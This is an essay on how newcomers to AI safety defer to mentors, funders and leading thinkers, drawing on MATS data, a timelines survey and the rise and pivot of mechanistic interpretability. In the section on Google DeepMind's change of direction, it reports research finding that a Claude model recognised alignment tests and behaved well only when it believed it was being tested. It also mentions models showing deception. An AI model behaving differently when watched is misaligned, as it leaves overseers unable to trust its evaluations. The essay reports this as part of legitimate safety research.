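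80,000 Hours also uses people's careers as examples in its advice. *AI safety researcher career review*, one of its older guides, tells the story of Catherine Olsson, who started a PhD on models of human vision. In 2018, while working at Google Brain, she also wrote a guide with 80,000 Hours for engineers. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives OpenAI's current staff two examples, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo. Leung once led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo is one of the people whose views on timelines forum users said they followed.

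Stories about successful careers can show a newcomer that a path exists. They are much weaker evidence about which path is best, because profiles rarely cover engineers who took the same job and achieved little. They can also encourage readers to treat someone's successful career as evidence for that person's opinions.

Thomas-Walters found one fairly direct piece of evidence of 80,000 Hours' influence on careers. When 80,000 Hours was helping organisations to recruit, it counted 15 cases in which the organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This is evidence of influence over who gets hired, but it doesn't show what those people believed.

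### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

In advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Its winter 2027 announcement counts 631 alumni and puts the share at 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The two percentages cover different groups, so they don't necessarily show a decline. The summer 2026 programme was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

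MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose the mentors, the mentors choose the fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. MATS staff oversee every step. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take only 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 or more. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7 to get a wider range of research, partly in case its advisers were biased.

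These twelve people therefore had a lot of influence over which agendas 80 newcomers could work on. MATS published the twelve people's fields and the kinds of organisation they came from, but a commenter found this uninformative and asked for their names, so that people would know whom to hold accountable. This applies Clarke's request to an institution.

A central choice like this can also correct an imbalance. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to appoint an advisory board and reduce its focus on interpretability. A year later, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. Left to choose for themselves, newcomers might have kept crowding into interpretability, the most famous subfield.

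About 2,200 people applied for MATS fellowships in summer 2026, according to MATS (2026). A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and graded the rest. About 600 applicants on the experimental research track reached the mentors, who drew up their own shortlists. MATS made about 120 offers across all its tracks.

The application also asked people to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. In MATS's unsigned analysis of the results, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score made at least one mentor's shortlist, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't shortlisted, where 50% would mean that scores didn't help predict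 shortlisting. Among applicants for experimental research who had reached the mentors, the figure was 61%.

MATS wanted to know whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons, but this question seems a strange way to find out. A newcomer who has memorised the standard answer will score better than someone who has studied the question for a year and reached an unusual conclusion. The score may not itself have kept anyone out, since people who know the field well may both match the ordering and be better researchers. Even so, the analysis recommends the question as a cheap and effective screen. The evidence for this shows only whom the mentors wanted, and they may have wanted people who agreed with them.

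The mentors at least differ among themselves. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, wrote in the comments on Thomas-Walters's post that mentors are MATS's "main client" and that they, rather than its staff, decide which fellows get in. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the rankings of applicants by 25 mentors or teams with a central score for applicants' skills. The correlations run from −0.60 to +0.88, where +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Some lists had only five names, so the individual correlations are unreliable. But the spread suggests that mentors use their own criteria or are partly guessing, and either would make it harder for a single central opinion to decide who gets in.

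Applicants also choose among mentors. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted a place, 40 (37%) joined their first choice of mentor or team and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 18 joined a team they hadn't listed, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Excluding those 18, 73% got one of their top three.

Most fellows may not have believed in their mentor's agenda when they arrived. Some people applied to more than 20 teams, and hardly any of them could have considered every team's agenda the most promising. Many probably wanted a good mentor and were willing to work on whatever that mentor was doing. This is a sensible way to learn research, as long as fellows remember afterwards why they chose the topic.

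### Who sets the project

How much a fellow can question depends heavily on her mentors. One team in summer 2026 was building tests of how well AI can defend computer systems. Its mentors told applicants they would "assign the project direction" and let fellows choose their tactics. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI, planned to discuss his research with fellows and agree on topics by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, the mentor and fellow pick a project that suits both the centre's goals and the fellow's interests.

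For the largest group of mentors, Anthropic first organised a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows could also pitch ideas, and then had about a week to try projects before giving their preferences. Whoever had pitched a project usually became its main mentor and had the final say on important decisions.

Hearing dozens of pitches is a good way to learn that experienced people disagree. But the researchers chose their pitches from work they already wanted done, and a week is hardly enough time to judge whether a project would make AI safer, even if it is enough to see whether the code runs.

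Nanda's group shows how mentors can pass on strategic views along with research skills. He asks what stands between the present and where people want to be by the time AGI arrives, then looks for parts of that problem that researchers can study on today's models. A fellow can disagree with him about which problem to work on, but would find it much harder to join the group while doubting that researchers can learn much about AGI from today's models. He has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, so even a view he holds loosely can spread widely.

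### Four pressures on fellows

The LessWrong writer who talked to about 75 fellows thinks they skip the large questions because of four pressures, not laziness. These pressures would affect a careful person as well as a careless one.

Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, which is barely enough to get a project going. A fellow who spends three weeks wondering whether her project makes sense has used up at least a quarter of her time. MATS grants extensions of 6 to 12 months to more than 80% of the fellows who apply for them, which relieves some of the time pressure, but usually after a fellow has committed to a topic.

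In most fellowships, the fellow is expected to work on some part of her mentor's research agenda. The writer thinks this is often a great way to learn research, but it isn't compatible with spending three weeks on whether the whole approach is wrong. The writer adds that a fair number of mentors let their fellows do more or less what they like.

Fellows who want jobs also need something to show employers, and a paper is easier to show than a better understanding of when alignment is hard. A mentor who discussed this problem on LessWrong recalled spending a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking, with a few blog posts at the end, and believed it had helped. The mentor looked for fellows who would be happy to do the same in a recent MATS programme, but didn't yet know how it would turn out. One reader replied that, as a newcomer, they had found it incredibly hard to find mentors who offered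 this, because most seemed to want someone to test a particular hypothesis.

Finally, it is embarrassing to admit during an AI risk fellowship that you don't know why AI is a risk. If the confused fellows all keep quiet, each may think they are the only one.

The writer met these fellows through programmes other than MATS, and nobody has measured any of the four pressures. Together, though, they would leave a newcomer who admits her confusion with no time to resolve it, and resolving it would give her nothing to show an employer.

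### What MATS does about deference

In 2023, Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* responded to critics who worried, among other things, that fellows would defer to their mentors and stop examining important assumptions. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn a mentor's view without adopting it. A month into the main part of the programme, each fellow had to submit a research plan with a threat model, a theory of change and a schedule. MATS mixed fellows of different mentors in housing and discussion groups, and invited speakers who disagreed with one another. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged from their mentors'.

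MATS also gave fellows support staff with whom they could discuss problems they wouldn't take to a mentor, and kept this support separate from evaluation. This seems a good way to help fellows who would be embarrassed to raise a problem with their mentor. Research managers still meet most fellows every week, but they now meet most mentors weekly too, and fellows may be less frank with someone who also meets their mentor.

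MATS fellows still submit a research plan midway through the programme. In the group that begins with Anthropic's pitch session, fellows get their projects in the second week, so they write the plan three or four weeks after starting work. A fellow who realises while writing it that she doesn't believe the threat model would have to start again with half the programme gone. It would be much easier for her to find a threat model that fits the project. This would be less of a problem if MATS asked for one page on the threat model before fellows chose their projects.

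The evidence on how well the plans work is thin. MATS reports that its alumni gave the plans a median grade of 76 out of 100 in winter 2023–24, but a fellow could earn a good grade by neatly copying her mentor's theory of change. On a ten-point scale, fellows thought they had improved by 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.25 in building a theory of change, the smallest of the four gains they reported.

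In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic claimed that by the end of a recent MATS programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said this didn't match his experience. He did think fellows now spend much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier. He welcomed this change because more and more mentors mainly want people who can carry out research. MATS had repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but fellows were less interested in them than in its seminars.

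Both men were relying on impressions, so the claim about half the fellows remains unsettled. Kidd's account still suggests that "download but don't defer" is hard to follow. Learning how a mentor thinks well enough to question him takes time, and a fellow who spends nearly all her time on experiments will probably end up taking his strategic views on trust.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and they assessed the programme's benefits themselves. The unsigned analysis is also inconsistent about how many respondents worked at AI safety organisations. Its table puts the share at 90% or more in eight of nine cohorts, but the summary below it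 says 50% to 80% or more. None of the listed benefits concerns beliefs, so the survey can't show whether alumni adopted their mentors' views.

Thomas-Walters looked at 17 training programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. She was interested in careers, but the lack of comparisons also makes it hard to tell whether the programmes change participants' opinions. Fellows who leave agreeing with their mentors may have applied to those mentors because they already agreed.

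In the comments on Thomas-Walters's post, one reader suggested choosing at random among the best applicants. Kidd was reluctant because he thinks that AGI may be only a few years away, that mentors volunteer their time and want the best people, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that her own proposal avoids these problems. Programmes already have scores for everyone who applied, so they could compare people who just got in with people who just missed, without changing any admissions decisions.

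MATS already asks applicants to rank the risks, so it could use the same comparison to study deference, which would be more useful than another placement rate. It could ask fellows and narrowly rejected applicants to rank the risks again a year later, and ask mentors for their own rankings. If fellows moved towards their own mentor's ranking but not towards other mentors', their mentor probably influenced them. The mentor may have done so by giving good reasons rather than through deference, so MATS would also have to ask fellows to explain their rankings and what would change their minds.

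### Funders

Someone who wants to continue her research after a fellowship often needs a grant, and then the grantmaker's strategy matters as much as her mentor's. If the main funder doesn't believe in her threat model, she may have few other funders to ask.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how few funders the field has. Government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, many of whom have close ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges. In 2024, MATS thanked Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, along with the Survival and Flourishing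 Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and several other donors, for making its programme possible.

Cotra and Karnofsky, whom forum users often followed on timelines, both worked for this funder. A fellow might read Cotra's forecast, hear similar dates from a mentor whose organisation depends on the funder's grants, and count these as two independent opinions. They may be, but she would have to ask the mentor where he got his dates to find out.

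Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed studies of what MATS achieves but hadn't published them. He thought its staff might be better judges than an outside evaluator, because assessing such work requires understanding AI strategy well. He may be right, but while the studies are unpublished, everyone else has to defer to the funder about whether the programme works. A commenter who wanted to support such evaluations thought publishing even the funder's rough calculations would be much better than nothing.

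Researchers, company staff and funders in this field tend to live in the same few places, mostly around San Francisco and London, and many are friends, housemates or couples. Transformer warns that people in such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

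Closeness does have benefits, according to the article. People who know each other share information quickly, which matters when the field is small and the technology moves fast. Alex Altair, who recently had to choose people for a new research team, found it much easier to judge those he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who post on LessWrong instead can get detailed criticism within days.

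These benefits are greatest for technical work, where an experiment often exposes a bad idea quickly. But a bad idea about what governments will do can circulate among the same small group for years, with everyone hearing it from people they like and respect.

Transformer's evidence consists of interviews and examples, so it can't show how much funding changes researchers' views. Funders may persuade researchers, or they may choose researchers who already agree with them. Either way, a newcomer who looks at the researchers with funding and office space will see more agreement than she would among everyone who has studied the question.

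### The first job

Employers decide what the work is for, and AI companies may also decide what staff can say about it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts come from people who have left the same company. If these accounts are typical, newcomers who learn from what such companies publish get a filtered picture of what their researchers think.

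The steps can also overlap. At the start of a fellowship, a researcher from Anthropic may pitch a project. If a fellow picks it, he supervises her work for three months and may later write her reference. Fellows in this group often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. He need not push his opinions on her, and he may be delighted if she disagrees. But she doesn't know that in advance, and she risks the most by disagreeing during the fellowship, when she could most easily ask him about his views.

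## Three cases in which many people followed a few

People who share an opinion may have copied it from the same person, or they may all have been convinced by the same argument. One way to tell is to ask what they would believe if that person had said something else and the arguments had stayed the same. We can't observe this directly, but people sometimes say why they chose a view, and sometimes the person they followed changes course. Both have happened in AI safety, in the cases of decision theory at MIRI, AI timelines and mechanistic interpretability.

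### Decision theory at MIRI

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions. It was part of MIRI's early technical research, and outsiders often wondered what it had to do with the danger from AI.

When people asked Benson-Tilsen this in about 2016, he answered that a better decision theory would show what kinds of agent are possible. Researchers could then understand reflective stability, which is roughly whether an agent that can rewrite itself would choose to stay the way it is. From that they could learn how the possible designs differ, and so what a designer can adjust to set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he wishes he had instead said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics.

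He still thinks the longer answer was true and useful, which makes his case hard to spot from outside. Someone who challenged him in 2016 would have found that he knew the argument and could defend it, and would probably have concluded that he had thought the matter through. He had to some extent, but by his own account the argument wasn't the main reason he was there.

His account leaves some doubt about what he would have done without Yudkowsky. Someone who likes mathematics and wants to work on AI safety might have chosen a similar problem anyway. He is also recalling his motives about nine years later, after coming to think the deference did harm.

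Benson-Tilsen thinks Yudkowsky's choices had "founder effects" on the people trying to reduce the danger from AGI, as the traits of a few settlers can spread through an island's population. He tentatively suggests that one such effect was that the group put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. He blames a correlated failure, in which many people made the same mistake because they deferred to the same person. He says they could have stayed open to other approaches, including ones they didn't want to work on or didn't know how to evaluate.

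The evidence for this is weaker, because he can report his own reasons but not everyone else's. Yudkowsky's essays probably attracted people who enjoyed mathematics and philosophy, and these people may have preferred technical work no matter who recommended it. Others may have decided for themselves that it was hopeless to try to persuade the world to give up a valuable technology when most of the world thought AI safety was nonsense.

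Later events somewhat support this second explanation. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky no longer thinks a fundamental scientific understanding of intelligence is a plausible goal. Another complained that people in the field still more or less dismiss a pause in AI development because it has too little political support, although big political changes often look impossible until they happen. If people had neglected persuasion only because they were following Yudkowsky, they should have taken more interest in it once he lost faith in the technical approach. Those who still dismissed a pause in 2025 either had their own reasons or were following someone else by then.

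### Whether the mistakes were visible

Wei Dai, who thought Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes were obvious at the time, said he had written posts and comments arguing against them. Besides the plan to win the race with a small team, he listed four:

- Yudkowsky aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too.
- He expected hard problems to give way too quickly, including decision theory itself, which Dai considers far from solved about 16 years later.
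- He wrote very confidently and didn't push back when people deferred to him too much.
- He concentrated on one danger, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, and still gives too little attention to the others.

If Dai is right, the counterarguments were available and most people carried on as before. They may have been deferring to Yudkowsky, or they may have read both men and thought Yudkowsky had the better case. Dai recognised this ambiguity and asked whether Yudkowsky's judgements had been reasonable given what people knew, whether seeing the mistakes took rare ability, or whether a halo effect or Yudkowsky's confident style had stopped people from noticing them.

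Benson-Tilsen thought this was a good question but off the topic of his post, and answered only part of it. He agreed that his age had mattered, and said he couldn't have become an expert on such questions when he was "just a kid" starting to think about how to help. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been fairly young when he did much of his strategic thinking, and that newcomers could build on Yudkowsky's writing. Benson-Tilsen also thought people naturally defer to stay in agreement with their group about what matters. Dai also asked about money, since an organisation Yudkowsky founded had been paying Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen replied that he felt being paid made him more obliged not to defer.

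They also disagreed about what Yudkowsky's writing shows. Dai thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but less good at judging which overall approach to take, and that people had trusted his judgment because of his explanations. Nanda made a similar point about research and strategy, but both of the skills Dai distinguished belong to strategy. Benson-Tilsen thought that having written so much of the background was strong evidence that Yudkowsky was good at strategy itself. He added that Yudkowsky had probably also done more than anyone else to improve the chances of social victory, by building up the community. This is in tension with the claim that Yudkowsky's influence led people to neglect social victory, although both could be true.

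One commenter instead blamed Yudkowsky's circle for drawing talented young people into building AI. Someone replied by asking who had predicted this in 2006 or 2010. The same question applies to social victory. Dai's old posts can show that somebody objected to parts of the plan at the time, but it is easier to see in 2025 which objections mattered.

### Whom people followed on timelines

Clarke and McCaffary asked 91 forum users about deference on AI timelines in October 2022, so in this case it doesn't have to be inferred from what people worked on. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any answer below them. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone further down. Cotra was therefore named at least about four times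 as often as anyone outside these five people.

Clarke and McCaffary checked whether this depended on how they counted by giving three points to each respondent's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. The order changed a little, but the overall result stayed the same.

Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. The "Open Philanthropy cluster" contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another cluster, and Kokotajlo had his own. The grouping matters because a respondent who ranked Cotra first, Karnofsky second and Christiano third might seem to have three independent advisers, when much of their advice came from the same reasoning. Three of the five people whom respondents named most often, other than themselves, were in the Open Philanthropy cluster. They say that other groupings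 would be reasonable.

The survey had two weaknesses: its sample was self-selected, and it recorded names but not weights, reasons or dates. Suppose one respondent read all of Cotra's report, changed two of its assumptions and reran the numbers, while another heard her forecast date at a party and adopted it. If both named her first, their answers would count the same, though only the second would have accepted almost any date she gave.

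Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as deferring and what counted as their own judgment. One commenter suspected that people with their own views had more reason to respond, because having your own views is "cool". Another suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?", because admitting to yourself that you have no view is uncomfortable even in an anonymous survey.

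At least one respondent later thought they had probably reported an independent view when they really had some disagreements with other people's methods, a lot of confusion, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's forecast of five or seven years had influenced the respondent a lot, although they would have given both less weight if seeing them for the first time.

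If many respondents were like this, the survey understates how much people were deferring. It may also understate the influence of the leading names, because some of the people named less often may have got their own timelines from Cotra or Kokotajlo.

The respondents mostly followed individuals. One commenter was surprised by how little weight they gave to Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and to the large surveys of AI experts. The commenter was glad, because many of the surveyed experts seem to hold inconsistent views and forecasting isn't their job. Another pointed out that Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, had given less weight to Cotra than the respondents did, and more to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters. People who thought about the weights could evidently reach different answers, so Cotra's lead on the forums may have been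 partly due to how well known she was there. The length and detail of her report may also have contributed, since they gave readers more to examine than a bare number does.

The survey took place just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to whom people follow in 2026. Kokotajlo, for example, has since become much better known through *AI 2027*. In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen wrote that most of the resources for reducing the danger from AI were "directed by a presumption that AGI is coming in less than a decade". He thought this consensus was somewhat overconfident. He also thought it was less of a consensus than it seemed, because many people were mainly deferring to a few leading thinkers or to everyone around them.

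He gave no figures, and by 2025 people had another good reason to agree, since they had all watched the same AI systems improve for three years. Two people who had never heard of Kokotajlo could both have shortened their timelines after using those systems. A survey that asked people for their timelines and whose views they follow would help to separate deference from shared evidence. Kokotajlo's followers are probably deferring if they give dates close to his and change them when he does, and people with the same knowledge who follow someone else don't.

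### The growth of mechanistic interpretability

The third case involves many more people than the first, but there is much less testimony about it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls Olah one of the first people to try, in a truly systematic way, to open up neural networks and understand all their pieces. He acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view of this history. Nanda learned the subject from Olah and then taught it to dozens of others.

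Some of interpretability's growth reflects the growth of AI safety as a whole. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, so almost every subfield must have gained people. The share of newcomers who chose interpretability is therefore more informative than the number who did.

*MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that about a fifth of fellows' final projects were on mechanistic interpretability, and a third were on evaluations and demonstrations of what AI systems can do. In the following winter's programme, MATS found that 52% of final presentations featured interpretability of some kind. This category is broader than mechanistic interpretability, which may explain some of the apparent rise.

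Nanda's own popularity explains only part of that winter's figure. He admitted 30 people to a month of online training, and 10 of them went on to the main programme, which had 63 fellows. If every fellow gave a presentation, about 33 of the 63 presentations featured interpretability. Without Nanda's 10, the figure would be 23 out of 53, or 43%.

MATS then tried to reduce the subfield's share. By one informal count, about 8 of the 23 mentors that winter worked on mechanistic interpretability, and 11 of 39 did the next summer. But interpretability was still the most popular subject among applicants and people who wanted to be mentors.

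Interpretability was still popular in 2026. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* classifies 8 of the 34 teams doing experimental research that summer as interpretability teams. It leaves out Nanda's team, which chose its fellows separately. In total, 604 people applied to at least one of those 8 teams. The 13 teams working on AI control and oversight attracted only slightly more people, 627, although one team belongs to both groups and people could apply to several teams.

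### Hendrycks's charge

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has received far more attention than its results deserve. They write that attention should depend on the field's track record rather than mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

Most of their article reviews past research. Saliency maps, an early technique, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that these maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so the maps can't have revealed much about what the model had learned. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components in a large language model that seemed to be involved in one task. When the team slightly changed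 the task's format, those components did worse, which suggests that other parts of the model were also involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that more than a decade of work has produced practically no returns.

If that is right, it is reasonable to ask why so many people kept joining. But the article doesn't name any grant, or any researcher who chose the subject because Anthropic's leaders liked it. It mentions an essay in which Amodei called for more work on interpretability, but the essay came out in April 2025, more than a year after the subject made up half of the presentations at MATS. Amodei and his colleagues may well have had influence earlier, through Anthropic's support for Olah's team, but the article doesn't trace that influence.

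Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument, since the article recommends a rival approach he helped develop, representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. The article also offers another explanation for interpretability's appeal, which is that AI researchers tend to be mathematically inclined and so are drawn to the idea of a complete, mechanistic account. Someone with those tastes might have chosen interpretability without Olah's influence.

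A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* told the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", gave Olah as the example, and called the field's disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter was apparently Hendrycks, since he cited Hendrycks's earlier criticisms as his own. He said he had left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems as early as 2021. Many readers disagreed. One replied that some people really do have far more influence on a field than others, and that LessWrong is right to value them. That reply is close to the exception Nanda makes for ground-breaking research. If Olah had opened up a subject that most people thought impossible, newcomers had a fair reason to expect more from it.

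### Other reasons to choose it

Newcomers also had practical reasons to study models' internals. A fellow with ten weeks needs a problem she can finish, and many of these experiments produce results within days. The Google DeepMind team notes that simple techniques such as probing and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity) need less computing power, which helps researchers outside the big companies.

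Interpretability work may also be good training. Nanda and his colleagues say that it teaches people to form several hypotheses about a confusing phenomenon, design experiments that could disprove them, and look closely at what a model is doing in a particular case. They admit that these skills aren't unique to interpretability. But a newcomer who wants these skills can sensibly choose the field while doubting that it will ever make AGI safe, without deferring to anyone's strategic view. This defence is easier to make afterwards, though, when researchers who have changed direction have an interest in saying that their earlier years weren't wasted.

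Sometimes established academics followed newcomers and money. Transformer cites a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers who study language models. They describe how the demand for advisers pushed some academics to take up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Their account supports Hendrycks's suspicion of funders better than anything in his own article does, though it is a wry remark without figures.

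Outside this circle, interpretability was not the safe choice. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that people in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. A student who chose it against her department's advice was deferring less to academics, though she may have been deferring more to people on LessWrong.

### The change at Google DeepMind

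Nanda's gradual change of direction could show whether people were following him or his arguments. By March 2025, his team had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features that researchers hope people can understand. By July, when Wiblin interviewed him, he had given up hope that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. Around the start of December, the team announced that it was turning to "pragmatic interpretability".

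Nanda and his colleagues gave two main reasons. First, AI models had become much more interesting to study. They now show some of the behaviour that safety researchers had long worried about, such as deception, so researchers can work on it directly. Second, the ambitious programme had disappointed them, mainly because of the sparse autoencoders.

The team had spent much of 2024 on the autoencoders. It judged its progress mainly by how accurately the simpler features could reproduce the model's original activity, and found designs that did this better. But nobody could say how accurate the reproduction needed to be, or what a small improvement meant for safety. The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from understandable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders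 were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it has learned any facts about a particular person or place.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it thought it was in one. Jack Lindsey's Anthropic team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's activity associated with this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

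Other researchers could check the results, so none of this required anyone to trust Nanda's judgement. In its post, the team thanks several people who had made these points earlier, and says that Rohin Shah, a colleague at Google DeepMind, was right about many of them "well before we were". One commenter had announced a similar move almost a year before but had struggled to explain it beyond a general sense that the ambitious work wasn't succeeding. The team also denied that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google.

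But the post also asks other researchers to change direction, and that request depends on strategic views. Nanda and his colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. They say that readers who are confident AGI is much further off won't share some of their urgency, and that readers who mainly want to understand neural networks will find their approach less useful. A fellow who takes her timelines from Kokotajlo and her research direction from Nanda could easily think she has two separate reasons to hurry, though the second depends partly on the first.

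One critic thought that Nanda's way of choosing projects, by asking how each would help and how soon, steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind most great discoveries. In his view, older researchers at least knew what they had given up when they stopped trying to understand intelligence at a fundamental level. He feared that the next generation would give it up without knowing it had been an option. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that many people in the field simply believe such improvements can greatly reduce the danger.

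### Whether newcomers followed

There is little evidence that newcomers followed the change. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda, but it came out barely two weeks after the announcement, so most of the people it counts must have been doing such work already. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, mentions "seeing more of" the pragmatic view lately, but this is one person's impression. The MATS figures for 2026 don't separate ambitious from pragmatic interpretability. They show only that interpretability still attracted plenty of applicants after its best-known teacher had announced that full reverse-engineering was out of reach.

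Some people didn't follow. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, answered with an essay called *In Defense of Curiosity*, and a post titled *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared within a week. But disagreeing in public may be harder for a fellow looking for a job than for an established researcher.

Even a large shift among newcomers wouldn't prove that they had deferred to Nanda's team, because the team gave good arguments along with its announcement. The clearest sign of deference would be people changing direction while rejecting the premises of those arguments. For example, a student might expect AGI in 40 years and want above all to understand how neural networks work, but drop her project because Nanda dropped his.

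### Comparing the evidence

The evidence of deference is strongest for timelines, because dozens of people said whom they followed and the most likely errors in their answers would understate deference. But the survey can't show how much Cotra or anyone else changed respondents' beliefs. Benson-Tilsen's account of decision theory is more revealing about motives, because he describes how his real reason differed from the one he gave. The account is good evidence about him and suggests that his colleagues may have deferred too, since they worked in the same small group with one dominant thinker. His claim that deference made the whole group neglect persuasion is much less certain.

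The evidence for deference is weakest in mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks shows that many people chose a subject whose results he considers poor, but he assumes their motive. Tractable problems, mathematical tastes and the supply of mentors could explain most of those choices. Some deference is still likely, because so many fellows learned the subject from so few people. Asking those fellows privately why they chose it might produce answers no more reliable than the one Benson-Tilsen gave in 2016. It would be better to ask whether they would continue if Nanda stopped. He has given up the ambitious version, so the people who were working on it in 2025 have already had to decide whether to continue.

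## When following others makes a whole field less accurate

Suppose Cotra's timelines forecast was better than anything the people who followed it could have produced themselves, so they were all right to follow it. The forums could still have ended up with a worse overall picture than if nobody had. People who defer usually improve their own opinions, but they also stop telling others what they would have concluded on their own. Most of the harm from this falls on other people, so a sensible person may defer even when the group would be better off if she didn't.

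### How a cascade starts

The standard model comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, but it applies equally well to a choice between two research agendas. One agenda is better, and at first nobody has any idea which. Each newcomer studies the question and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Newcomers can see which agenda earlier people chose, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

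Ana chooses an agenda first, following her signal. Ben chooses next and can infer her signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he chooses the same agenda. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

- Both signals are right in 49% of cases, and both people choose the better agenda.
- Both signals are wrong in 9% of cases, and both people choose the worse one.
- The signals disagree in the other 42%. Half the time the coin tells Ben to follow his own signal, so he and Ana choose differently (21%). Otherwise he copies Ana, who is as likely to be right as wrong, so both choose the better agenda in 10.5% of cases and the worse one in 10.5%.

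In total, both choose the better agenda with probability 0.595 and the worse one with probability 0.195, and they split with probability 0.21.

Now Chloe arrives. She sees Ana and Ben on agenda A, but her own signal favours B. For her, the chance that A is better is

(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 57%.

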